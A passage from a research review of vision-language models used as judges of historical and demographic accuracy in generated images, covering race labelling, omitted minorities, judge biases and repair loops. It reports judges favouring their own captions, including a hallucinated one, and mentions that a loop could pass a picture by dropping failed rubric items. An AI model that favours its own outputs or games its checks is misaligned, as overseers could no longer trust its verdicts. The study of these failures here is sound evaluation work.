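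Including the background improves the results, and clothing and surroundings are useful clues in an ordinary photograph. But the check on a generated picture is supposed to find out whether the person fits the surroundings, and a judge that infers race from the scene might miss a person who doesn't.

Larger commercial models may do better, but accuracy also depends on the number of categories. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), the FairFace classifier labelled 40,000 generated images with 78.9 percent accuracy when there were five racial categories and 87.9 percent when there were four. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 95.7 percent on four categories, after leaving out the Middle Eastern and Latino labels because classifiers often confuse them with others.

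Comparisons between people are easier still. In the *Melange* (2026) benchmark, seven models picked which person in a picture had a particular attribute, averaging 99.7 percent accuracy on gender and 93.8 percent on race. *BiasIG* (2026) reports that extra training raised an InternVL model's accuracy on race from 74.3 to 98.6 percent on 1,000 generated images.

All these figures measure agreement with labels that are themselves uncertain. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), four people labelled perceived race in pictures from DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.74. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026), two people and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 300 generated faces. The two people's agreement with each other was 0.786, and Gemini's average agreement with them was nearly as high, at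 0.715.

The Hispanic label was much less reliable. Agreement among the three was only 0.463, and at least one of them had labelled most of the disputed faces White. This is unsurprising because people of Hispanic origin can have almost any appearance. Mucher and colleagues also point out that a generated face has no correct label. Unlike a photograph, it doesn't show a real person who could say how they identify.

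A real person's racial identity can differ from what their appearance suggests. Walter White, who led the American civil rights organization NAACP in the 1930s and 1940s, was Black and had fair skin, blond hair and blue eyes. If a rubric included "the leader of the NAACP is Black", a judge that labelled faces by appearance would reject an accurate portrait of him. An edit to fix this supposed error would darken his skin. The rubric for a known individual should describe the person's appearance and omit racial categories.

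For groups of people, the judge should use the coarsest distinction that is enough to check the prompt. For the signers of the Declaration of Independence, it only needs to detect anyone who is clearly not White or clearly a woman. Today's judges can do that fairly well, though not perfectly. Sorting every face into seven racial categories adds errors without improving this check.

### Groups that were there but are little remembered

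The more serious danger is that a judge will read the picture correctly and still reject an accurate depiction. This can happen when a group was present only in small numbers, or when most accounts leave it out.

One of the prompts that journalists gave Gemini in 2024 was for a US senator from the 1800s. A language model might well write a rubric for it that says "the senator is a white man". This would correctly reject an image of a woman, since no woman served in the Senate until 1922. But it would also wrongly reject an image of a Black man, since Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, both of Mississippi, took their seats in 1870 and 1875. The error is easy to miss because the rule is true of nearly every senator of that century.

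The American women's suffrage movement is a harder case. *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention* (Shaw, Ye et al., 2025) describes a study participant who was making a collage about the movement. The participant hesitated to include non-White women because many of the movement's leaders held racist views, but changed their mind after reading that Black women had led their own suffrage organizations.

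A judge could make the same mistake. In March 1913, the Black journalist Ida B. Wells went to Washington for a national suffrage parade, where white organizers wanted Black women to march separately at the back. Wells refused and joined the Illinois delegation during the march. A rubric writer with information about the segregation but not about Wells could easily conclude that everyone in the delegation was white.

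If the entry listed only White women, an accurate picture of the delegation, with Wells included, would score 6/7 on DoFaiR's involved-group accuracy and have a diversity divergence of 1/7. A picture without her would get perfect scores on both. In a repair loop, the judge's feedback might lead to an edit that removed her from the delegation, as the organizers had tried to do.

Wan and colleagues took some care to avoid such omissions. Their system searches for each racial group by name. The average entry lists 2.3 groups as involved but only 1.3 as dominant, so DoFaiR does record many minorities. But GPT-4o had to cite a passage for every group, and the researchers removed any group without one, so a group that Wikipedia doesn't mention counts as absent. The human check found that about 7 percent of the involved-race labels were wrong, but Wan and colleagues don't report what share of those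 errors were missing groups.

A safer rubric would require separate evidence that a group was absent. The Senate has a complete list of its members, so the rubric can require the absence of women before 1922. It can also require a group's absence from an institution whose rules excluded that group, provided the rules were enforced. If no source shows whether a group was present, its presence should be an open item that the judge does not score.

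When sources show that a small minority was present, a picture can plausibly include its members but usually doesn't have to. If 5 percent of a large crowd belonged to some group and a picture shows ten people chosen at random, there is a 60 percent chance that none of them belongs to the group, so pictures with and without such a person can both be accurate. The balance may still matter, because a picture of the 1913 parade with Black and white women in equal numbers, marching together in every delegation, would hide the segregation that Wells was resisting. The judge could reject that picture and still accept one that shows Wells.

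### Whether a system should enforce plausibility

Even if the check were perfectly accurate, people would disagree about when to use it. Those who put historical accuracy first argue that a historical picture is also a claim about the past. The Verge made this kind of complaint about Gemini's senators. In the study by Shaw and colleagues, one participant who was shown racially mixed soldiers from the Second World War worried that such pictures would promote "colorblind racism". Another said that the people in a racially diverse picture of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked modern and out of place.

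Shaw and colleagues question whether there is always a clear line between prompts that should produce a range of people and prompts that shouldn't. They point to *Hamilton*, the Broadway musical in which people of color play the Founding Fathers. Audiences widely praised it despite the historically inaccurate casting. Unlike Gemini's pictures, though, the musical had an audience that knew about the casting and understood it as an artistic choice. If a generator changes the people without disclosing it, the viewer may not know that they were changed.

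Their experiment offers some support for openness. The 29 participants made collages with four interfaces. One rewrote prompts to add diversity, much as Gemini reportedly did. Another searched Wikipedia for disputed aspects of the subject and proposed several interpretations, with reasons, before drawing anything. Participants gave diversity as a reason for nearly half of the images they chose with the Wikipedia interface, compared with only about a quarter with the automatic rewriting. Many rejected the images made from rewritten prompts as inaccurate or inauthentic.

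This is fairly weak evidence about users in general, because all the participants were students at one American university. The study also measured how much people reconsidered their first ideas, not how accurate their final pictures were. But it suggests that people object less to an unexpected person in a picture when they can see why that person is there.

Others would follow the user's stated intent. This is hard to object to when the request is explicit, as when a user asks for the signers of the Declaration to be drawn as women. It is less helpful when the user hasn't thought about the question. One participant typed "the signing of the Declaration of Independence" with the American one in mind, and was surprised when the interface brought up Haiti's. Most people who type those words probably mean the American declaration, so a system could reasonably draw that by default and mention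 the alternative.

For present-day prompts, there may be no fact to enforce. About 5 percent of American lawyers are Black, but the prompt "a lawyer" doesn't refer to anyone in particular. Mucher and colleagues measure how far generators depart from census figures, but decline to recommend demographic accuracy as the preferred benchmark. One school might want pictures that match its local population, while another might want to show pupils a wider range of possibilities. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić similarly treat plausibility as one consideration among several for images of the past.

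The case for enforcement is therefore strongest when the prompt asks for a real event or real people, the record is clear, and the user hasn't asked for a change. In other cases, an automatic correction would have much the same fault as Gemini's hidden intervention, because it would change the people in the picture to suit a rule the user never saw. It would be better to show the picture with a short note, such as "no women served in the Senate before 1922", and let the user decide whether to change it.

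A note in the chat window won't help people who see the picture later, though. *Hamilton*'s audience knows it is watching a musical, but a saved image can end up in a school presentation with no explanation. If a system allows recasting in photorealistic historical scenes, it should probably explain the change in a visible caption on the image.

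## Biases the judge brings to the check

Repeating the check may correct a random misreading, but a bias skews the verdict in the same direction each time. The biases have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

### Knowledge priors

A knowledge prior is what a model expects to see because of its training, whatever the image shows. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) measured its effect in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*. They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to an Adidas shoe, and asked five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to count the legs or stripes.

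The models got every answer right on unaltered pictures but averaged only 17 percent on altered ones, where about three quarters of their answers matched the expected one. That average includes optical illusions and invented grids. On the five kinds of familiar object (animals, logos, flags, chess pieces and game boards), accuracy was about 9 percent. Repeating each experiment five times changed mean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

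One of the test questions, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", has the same form as a rubric item. On questions like this, the models answered correctly for every original picture but for about 25 percent of the altered ones. A judge with the same accuracy in a repair loop would reject no correct pictures and catch about 25 percent of the faulty ones. If 20 of 100 pictures had an error of this kind, about 15 would get through.

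Newer models do better but still have the problem. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6 percent on the ordinary pictures to 49.5 percent on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. On the altered pictures, 77 percent of the models' wrong answers were the usual number, so most of these errors were not simple miscounts.

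Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures (96.9 percent) but got only 47.5 percent of the altered ones right, and two open models did better on those. A developer who tests a judge only on accurate pictures would therefore learn little about how many errors it catches.

The models noticed missing parts less often than extra ones. They gave the usual number of parts for 64 to 67 percent of pictures with a part removed, compared with 22 to 36 percent of pictures with a part added.

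Neither study tested historical scenes, so applying their findings to such scenes is an inference. Suppose a generator draws the Statue of Liberty with six spikes on its crown. A judge that recognizes the statue may answer "yes" to "Does the crown have seven spikes?" because the real crown has seven. The risk is probably greatest for famous scenes, where the judge's prior is strongest, and for required items that are missing.

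The same prior could also cause a false rejection. A judge biased toward a green statue might describe an accurate copper-brown one as green and fail it.

That second error seems less likely, because models are fairly good at reporting unexpected colours. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured everyday objects, making strawberries blue, for example, and asked three small open models "What color is this strawberry?" The models answered correctly for 82 to 84 percent of the recoloured objects, compared with 82 to 87 percent of the ordinary ones. Most errors were disagreements over similar hues, such as gold and orange.

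Colour is probably easier than counting because it usually covers the whole object, while counting requires the model to locate each part. The objects also came from pictures with a white background, which probably contributed to the difference because background matters a lot.

The study also found the opposite error, in which the picture changed the models' answers about the world in general. When the question was "What color are most strawberries?", accuracy was 84 to 87 percent with an ordinary picture but only 38 to 47 percent with a recoloured one.

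The model that writes the rubric should not see the generated image, because it might treat a green statue in the image as evidence that the statue was green in 1890. The "additional" items in Yu and colleagues' system may have this weakness, since the system writes new requirements for things it finds in the finished image. It would be safer for one model to list the unexpected objects and for another, which hasn't seen the image, to specify how they should look.

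Researchers have tried several ways to weaken the prior in counting tasks.

| Change | Study | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the background | Vo and colleagues | From 17.1% to 38.1% |
| Give o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming | Vo and colleagues | From 23.2% to 25.1% |
| Blur everything except the counted parts | Alzahrani and colleagues | Up 4.3 points |
| Warn that some pictures are altered | Alzahrani and colleagues | From 49.5% to 53.8% |
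| Let the model reason first (four models) | Alzahrani and colleagues | Up 3.8 points |

Removing the background helped most, although the models still got most answers wrong. Telling them to double-check, or to rely only on details in the image, barely helped. This is a concern for FAGER, whose main protection against priors is an instruction to answer from visible evidence.

The tools helped so little partly because o4-mini used them on only 30 percent of the questions. A system could instead crop the picture itself and show the judge an enlarged crown with no harbour behind it. The necessary information seems to reach the model. When Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision components, it got 95 percent of the leg-counting questions right.

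### Scores that follow stereotypes

A reward model, such as VQAScore, gives a picture a score. Developers use these scores to train generators, filter pictures or choose the best of several attempts. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores depend on the race and gender of the people shown.

Researchers found starting points from which a generator would draw, for example, an Asian woman when asked for "a photo of a doctor", then adjusted each starting point to raise the picture's reward score. Since the prompt doesn't mention race, a neutral measure of quality would give no reason to change the person's race. But 89 percent of the pictures of non-White people ended up classified as White when the score came from HPS, and 76 percent when it came from ImageReward, both of which learned from human preferences. With CLIP, the model behind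 CLIPScore, the figure was 36 percent. Pictures of White people overwhelmingly stayed White.

The researchers labelled race with software, which often gets it wrong. But when they adjusted the starting points to lower the score instead, the shift towards White people disappeared, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain it.

They also scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. The scores favoured men in occupations where most American workers are men, and women in those where most are women. Men also scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, but women didn't score higher in mostly male ones. VQAScore ranked White people highest when the description was positive and much lower when it was negative.

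In a repair loop, this bias could cause false rejections or skew the choice between accurate pictures. For the prompt "a US senator from the 1800s", a system that keeps the highest-scoring image might repeatedly discard an accurate picture of a Black senator such as Hiram Revels. For the signers of the Declaration of Independence, the same bias would happen to favour the right picture.

Even a moderate bias can noticeably change how often an image is chosen when a system picks one winner. Suppose four equally good candidates receive scores that vary at random, and one candidate shows a person from a disfavoured group. Without bias, that image would be chosen 25 percent of the time. If bias lowered its score by half a standard deviation, it would be chosen about 14 percent of the time.

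The gender effect was weaker in pictures with uniforms and workplaces than in plain portraits, so it may also be weaker in detailed historical scenes. A simple precaution is to use the rubric to decide which pictures pass, then choose among those at random. The study didn't test this precaution, or whether yes-or-no answers to rubric questions have the same bias as the scores.

A judge can also be useful for detecting stereotypes. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve people's ratings of how stereotypical 300 generated pictures were with those of two vision-language models. The models' ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.76 and 0.78, while the people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.65. The models are not necessarily better raters than people, because their ratings may have been compared with the average of the twelve human ratings, which would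 largely cancel out individual differences.

A model that can recognize a stereotype may still be biased by it. For example, it could rate a picture as highly stereotypical but give it a high score for matching the prompt.

Two judges can have different thresholds for evidence. Dai and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 whether pictures from neutral prompts showed the stereotypical attribute, its opposite or neither. GPT-5.4 answered "neither" for 60 percent of the pictures and Qwen3-VL for about 42 percent. The two chose opposite attributes for only 0.8 percent. So replacing one judge with the other would probably change the number of "neither" answers much more than it would reverse verdicts.

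For some attributes, "neither" is usually the only sensible answer. Both judges gave it for more than 70 percent of the benchmark's neutral pictures in each of the sexual orientation, nationality, disability and socioeconomic status categories. A rubric should leave such attributes out unless something visible, such as a uniform or a wheelchair, can establish them.

The generator's errors also tend to follow stereotypes, so a judge with the same stereotypes would be most lenient about the most likely errors. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man in every picture the researchers sampled. For scenes that it always drew stereotypically by default, 31 percent of the pictures still showed the stereotype when the prompt asked for the opposite. This figure doesn't apply to prompts in general, because the researchers selected scenes with stereotyped defaults.

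### Treating groups alike when the facts differ

Training a model to avoid stereotypes can make it overlook real historical differences. The US Senate had no women in 1850, but a judge that treats any distinction between men and women as unfair may accept a picture of a female senator from that year.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, measured this tendency in ten language models. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. Four sets contain descriptive questions, which have factual answers, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. The other four contain normative questions, which depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half.

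The benchmark has two measures:

- *DiffAware* is the share of questions requiring a distinction that the model answers correctly.
- *CtxtAware* takes the correct distinctions and divides them by the same number plus the cases where the model made a distinction it shouldn't have.

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions that require it, and wrongly does so in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its DiffAware score is 0.6, and its CtxtAware score is 600/800, or 0.75. DiffAware is similar to a judge's catch rate. CtxtAware falls when the model makes unnecessary distinctions, much as a judge's rejections become less reliable when it rejects good pictures.

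GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored 0.95 or more on two older fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models tended to score better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered DiffAware. The drop was larger on the normative questions, but some models also reversed correct factual answers. For example, a model's answer about which gender was overrepresented in an occupation would change from women, which was correct, to neither. Instructions to pay more attention to differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware. A judge given these instructions would probably catch more errors but also reject more of the accurate pictures.

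These were written questions put to models from 2024, so they are only indirectly relevant to pictures. This bias is most likely to enter through the rubric. A language model writing the rubric under a general instruction to be fair might leave out "no women among the senators", and the judge would then have no basis for rejecting a picture that shows them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models often recognize the relevant difference but default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule. In their remedy, the model first decides whether the situation calls for equal treatment or a distinction, then answers the question. This gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, even though one competing method had worked examples from the same set.

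In the two-step method, the model sometimes applied the equal-treatment rule in the first step instead of the second. Correcting the first step didn't always improve the final answer, and sometimes made it worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested only the normative questions, leaving out the descriptive ones because a wrong answer there could come from missing knowledge. That choice was reasonable for their purpose, but the descriptive questions matter more for historical pictures. The method could easily be adapted by having the rubric writer first decide whether the record establishes who was present. Wang and colleagues suggest retrieving documents to check the facts themselves.

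### Judges related to the generator

Companies may want to check their image generator with their own model, but a judge may favour the output of related models. The best evidence on this from vision-language models concerns image captions, written either by the judge itself or by another model.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 pictures. Every model then scored every caption, once with human-written captions for reference and once without. A model might rate its own captions highly because they are better, so the researchers' method, Philautia-Eval, compares each model's scores with those the other judges gave the same captions, and adjusts for how strict each judge is. A result above zero means that, after this adjustment, a judge scored a model's captions higher than the judges did on average.

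All 12 models had positive results for their own captions, both with and without the references. If there were no bias and the results were independent, the chance of all 12 being positive would be about 1 in 4,000. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that mentioned beehives and a beekeeper that weren't in the picture. Most judges scored it below their own average, but Gemini gave it full marks.

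The method measures bias in standard deviations, so it's unclear how much the bias matters in practice. If the judges nearly agreed on a model's captions, even a tiny difference could give a large result. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest self-preference, at 3.02, but that score doesn't measure how many accept-or-reject decisions would change.

Some judges also seemed to favour models from their own family. When the four Qwen-based models judged one another, 9 of the 12 results were positive. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that inherited parts of its training process or data.

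Evidence from text-only judges is mixed on whether they favour their own text or a related model's. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with human raters and with six unrelated judges. In one pairing, a judge's preference for English text from the related model LLaMA-3-70B was 5.2 points higher than the comparison would predict. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which five models chose between human and machine descriptions of products, papers and films. A model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which is compatible with no effect.

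That test was large enough that it would very probably have detected a five-point difference. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this interest. The paper also cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own text and nine disfavoured it.

The five models shared a strong preference for machine-written text in general. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for people. If this preference extends to generated images, choosing a judge unrelated to the image generator won't remove it.

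None of these studies tested a judge on pictures from a related generator. One suggested cause of self-preference is that a model gives high scores to wording it would be likely to produce. This could easily affect how a judge scores a chatbot's mixed answers when the text comes from a model in the judge's own family. It is less clear how it would affect the score for a picture, especially if the judge only answers questions about what is visible.

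### How generator and judge can be wrong together

Shared training data can cause a judge to miss errors even if it doesn't favor images from related models. If both the generator and the judge were trained on web data, that data probably included many of the same green statues and films with inaccurate costumes. The generator may then reproduce a common mistake, and the judge may accept it as normal.

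If a generator makes an error in 20 of 100 pictures and the judge misses 20 percent of errors, 4 faulty pictures pass the check. But if most of the errors come from gaps that the two models share, the judge might miss 60 percent, and 12 would pass. Tests with deliberately inserted objects, like AnachroBench, could therefore overestimate a judge's catch rate, because a generator might rarely make the same errors on its own, such as putting a golf cart in an old photograph.

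Whether a judge misses the same mistakes the image generator makes depends largely on the rubric. Vo and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked for an Audi with a five-ring logo, often drew the usual four rings. A judge that also expects four rings could still catch this mistake, because it would correctly see four rings and the rubric requires five. It would miss the mistake if the rubric were based on the same false belief as the image, such as that the Statue of Liberty was already green in 1890.

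Switching to another company's model may not solve this, since companies train on overlapping material. Koyama and colleagues found a strong mutual preference between two companies' models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. They couldn't determine the cause because the companies don't disclose their training data.

### Preferring the fuller answer

When judges compare written answers about a picture, they often choose the one with more information even if the picture contradicts it. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, call this informativeness bias. One question asked for the name of a park. One answer correctly said that the name wasn't visible, while the other invented a name and claimed it was carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although when asked the question directly, the same model correctly said that the name couldn't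 be determined.

On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with human choices 66.5 percent of the time when it saw the picture and 65.5 percent when it didn't. GPT-4o was 59 percentage points less accurate when people had preferred the less informative answer than when they had preferred the more informative one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 41 points less accurate. Some of that gap may arise because the cases where people preferred the less informative answer are harder, but the judges could answer the questions themselves, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

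Longer answers usually contain more information, so this could have been a preference for length. Making the answers equally long reduced the gaps to 45 and 34 points, so length explains only part of them.

Their proposed remedy, BIRCH, has the judge first correct both answers using the picture and then compare the originals with the corrected version. It reduced the bias by up to 17 percent and improved performance by up to 9.8 percent. It should suit mixed text-and-image answers, where a detailed but false caption could otherwise pass. For pictures alone, the closest equivalent to this bias would be a judge rewarding a detailed street scene despite its anachronisms, but these experiments didn't test that.

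Judges vary a lot in how much they use the picture. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 models score written answers from 1 to 10, then replaced the picture with a black rectangle or an unrelated image. A good judge should lower its score sharply, because nothing in the new picture supports the answer. The table gives the average drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop.

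| Judge | Black rectangle | Unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 68.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, with reasoning | 29.3% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.2% | 29.6% |

At GPT-5.1's average rate, an answer that first scored 9 would still get about 7.5 with no picture. Newer models may behave differently, but a developer can easily run the same test on any judge. For a rubric-based check, the developer would show the judge an unrelated picture and count how many questions it still answers with "yes".

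### What the usual remedies can fix

Supplying facts works best when the judge lacks them or doesn't apply them. In the invention-date experiment, GPT-4o improved greatly on anachronisms when it had the object's name and date. A sourced statement that no women sat in the Senate before 1922 should also make a judge less likely to apply the equal-treatment rule. But facts can't make a judge count spikes correctly. The models in the leg-counting test already knew how many legs a puma has, and that knowledge caused the error.

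Narrow questions avoid the problems of a vague overall score, but they do less about knowledge priors. Models did badly even on a question as narrow as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", and they did just as badly when asked to count the legs, so leaving out the expected number doesn't solve the problem. In Alzahrani and colleagues' tests, replacing the animal's name with a general word like "animal" made almost no difference, so the models' expectations must come mainly from recognizing the animal in the picture. Combining a narrow question with a close crop would probably help more.

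A judge from another family should reduce self-preference, at least in written answers, but is unlikely to help with knowledge priors. Vo and colleagues tested five models from three companies. All had counting accuracy between 14 and 20 percent on altered pictures, and each gave the expected answer about 75 percent of the time.

Panels of judges help when their members have different biases. A five-model version of Pomms, a weighted combination of models by Koyama and colleagues, had a self-preference score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. Its agreement with human ratings was about the same on one benchmark and slightly lower on another. Each model's self-preference carries less weight in a group of five, but the system has to run all five models.

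A panel is much less useful when its members make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures this for nine language models on a text-labelling task. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and the effective number of independent votes follows from it:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.391 between judges, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At the same correlation, three judges would be worth about 1.7 votes, and any number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. This may partly explain why the three-judge vote in HistVis helped so little.

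All nine judges were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one of the roughly 1,000 items. A system that sends disagreements to a human reviewer would miss all of these cases, because the judges agree.

For pictures, it may therefore be better to give the judges different inputs than to keep adding models. One judge could answer the rubric from the whole picture, another could count details in a crop, and a third could list the visible objects without the prompt. None of these studies tested such a panel. A developer could test one by making small changes to accurate pictures, such as removing a spike from the statue's crown, and counting how often all three judges miss the same change.

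## Correcting or regenerating an image after a failed check

When a picture fails its check, the system can edit it, rewrite the prompt and draw a new picture, draw several candidates and keep the best, or return the best attempt so far with a warning. The right choice depends mostly on what is wrong with the picture, and partly on how often the judge makes mistakes.

### Choosing a repair

Editing suits an image with one local error, such as a Métro entrance on an 1890s Paris boulevard, because it leaves correct details like the carriages and long skirts unchanged. Regenerating the whole image could introduce errors in those details.

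*T-GUI* (Lyu, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares editing a failed picture with redrawing it from a rewritten prompt. The system uses a single model, BAGEL, to draw, check and correct pictures. Both methods started from the same first pictures, used the same stopping rule and allowed up to four repairs. On a benchmark of prompt-following, editing scored 69.7 out of 100 for short prompts and 71.1 for long ones, compared with 65.8 and 68.1 for redrawing.

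The unrepaired pictures had scored 68.3 and 66.5, so redrawing made the results worse on short prompts. BAGEL is a fairly small model, and a stronger generator might make better use of a rewritten prompt.

Regenerating the image is still necessary when the main subject is wrong, since an editor can't easily turn a picture of a beach into one of the Statue of Liberty. It is also necessary if the system has no image editor.

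The new prompt needs careful wording, because image generators are bad at following negative instructions. *RS-Gen* (Bian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn negatives into positive descriptions, so that "do not keep the stickers" becomes "a solid and clean surface". For the Paris street, "a flower stall on the corner" would probably work better than "no Métro entrance". Some generators also accept a negative prompt, a separate list of things to leave out.

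Generating several candidate images from the same prompt is the simplest repair. It works when errors are random but does little when the generator makes the same mistake every time.

A warning is the last resort. It should name the failed item, as in "This picture shows a Métro entrance, but the first line opened in 1900", because users learn almost nothing from "This image may contain inaccuracies".

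### A loop with a fixed rubric

The following pseudocode combines these options. It uses the *required* and *plausible* labels described earlier.

```
rubric = write_rubric(user_prompt)      # never changes after this line
image  = generate(user_prompt)
best   = nothing

for round = 0 to max_repairs:
    result = judge(image, rubric)       # asks every question again
    if every required item is "yes" and no plausible item is "no":
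        return image

    if best is nothing or result has fewer "no" answers than best:
        best = (image, result)
    if round == max_repairs or best has no "no" answers:
        leave the loop

    if best shows the wrong main subject:
        image = generate(user_prompt + facts behind the "no" items)
    else:
        image = edit(best image, changes for the "no" items only)

return best image + warning that lists its failed and unconfirmed items
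```

The rubric has to stay fixed, because otherwise the system could pass a picture by dropping the item it failed. The judge answers every question again after each repair, since an edit that removes a Métro entrance might also remove a carriage. Each edit starts from the best picture so far, so that errors from a bad edit don't carry over into later ones. If the same edit fails twice, the system should change the instruction or the random seed.

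If the only unresolved answers for the best image are "unknown", such as one about an unreadable inscription, the loop stops and shows the user which details remain unconfirmed.

The loop also checks the last repair before returning anything. T-GUI doesn't, so if its fourth edit uses up the budget, it returns that image without checking it.

### Targeted questions and prompt revision

Lim and colleagues applied one round of FAGER's repairs to images from FLUX.1-dev, an open generator. When the main subject was wrong, FAGER added a constraint to the prompt and regenerated the image. With FLUX.1 Kontext as the editor, the average FAGER score on history prompts rose from 74.6 to 81.2.

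That gain closed only about a quarter of the gap to 100 on history prompts, while the same repair closed about 70 percent of the gap on product and culture prompts. Perhaps a product's packaging is easier to correct in one edit than a historical scene with several errors. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 87.8 on the same history prompts without any repair, so switching to a better generator helped more than repairing the weaker one's images.

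*CRAFT* (Kovalev, Kuvshinov and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that corrects pictures mainly by changing the prompt. Like the question-based methods described earlier, it checks each picture with yes-or-no questions written from the prompt, but the judge also gives a short reason for each "no". A language model then uses those reasons to revise the prompt. The loop keeps the picture with the most "yes" answers and stops early if every answer is "yes". When two pictures tie, the judge compares them side by side.

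*MAESTRO* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; not the DoFaiR team) uses a similar list of questions, but a judge chooses the best picture by comparing each new one with the best so far. The judge makes each comparison several times, with the pictures in both orders, because models can favour whichever comes first. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or after several rounds without improvement.

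For historical pictures, CRAFT's approach seems safer than Maestro's because it counts failed items first and uses overall preference only to break ties. Maestro's judge has to pick the "overall better image", so it could choose an attractive image of a farmer with an anachronistic wristwatch over a plainer one without the watch.

Maestro also tries to keep repairs from drifting away from what the user asked for. The language model sometimes revised fantastical prompts to make them more logical, which could remove the phone from a request for Napoleon checking his phone. Maestro therefore checks each revised prompt against questions derived from the original prompt and corrects any violations before generating the image.

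### Fixed requirements and vetoes

In *ImageRSI*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of the feedback matters. Their system lists the requirements in a request and keeps that list fixed through up to two repair rounds. If no image passes, it returns the highest-scoring one but doesn't count it as accepted.

In one experiment, the system could draw a second picture only if its judge had rejected the first. The table gives the share of 431 requests for which the final picture passed every item on a separate checklist.

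| What happened after a rejection | Requests fully satisfied |
|---|---|
| Nothing (first picture only) | 53.4% |
| Same prompt again, judge keeps the better picture | 55.0% |
| Prompt rewritten, knowing only that the picture failed | 56.6% |
| Prompt rewritten with the specific defects | 57.8% |
| The same, with the requirements held fixed | 65.7% |

The first three repairs gained between 7 and 19 requests each, so their order could easily be due to chance. Holding the requirements fixed made a much larger difference. One request was for a scientist presenting measurements to two assistants, and the first picture passed eight of ten items. A rewrite with no details about the defects added a third assistant and passed only six, while the targeted rewrite passed all ten.

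But some of the 12-point gain may come from ImageRSI's library of prompt-writing advice, which is drawn from earlier requests. With an empty library and the same kind of repair, the system satisfied only 55.7 percent of requests.

ImageRSI accepts an image only if the weighted average of the judge's five scores, each from 1 to 5, is at least 4.5. Even if the average is high enough, it rejects an image that scores 3 or lower for visual quality and, in most cases, one that scores 3 or lower for following explicit instructions.

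This is better than a plain average, but a low score for factual content can't reject an image by itself, and that score carries only a sixth of the total weight. A picture with 2 out of 5 for factual content and full marks for everything else averages exactly 4.5, so it passes. A system that checks historical accuracy would also need to reject any image with a low factual score, or any image that fails a required item.

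### Repairs that make the picture worse

More rounds of editing don't always help. T-GUI's score for long prompts dropped from 66.5 for unedited pictures to 65.7 after one edit, rose to 71.1 after four, then fell to 67.0 after five. Short prompts followed the same pattern, with the average below the unedited score after one or two edits. Lyu and colleagues chose four edits because that setting scored highest on this benchmark, so the gain at four is probably slightly overstated.

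Lyu and colleagues had ten people examine 30 edits that had lowered an image's score and say what went wrong. Each person could give more than one reason per edit.

| Reason | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| The error was real, but the edit failed to correct it | 42% |
| The edit fixed the error but damaged something else | 32% |
| The feedback asked for a change to something already correct | 17% |
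| Successive edits undid each other | 16% |

In this sample, the editor caused more of the failures than the judge's feedback did. A better judge would not have prevented most of them, but checking the result and keeping the earlier picture when the edit made it worse might have. When BAGEL chose the best picture from the whole sequence instead of returning the last one, the five-edit score for long prompts recovered from 67.0 to 71.1.

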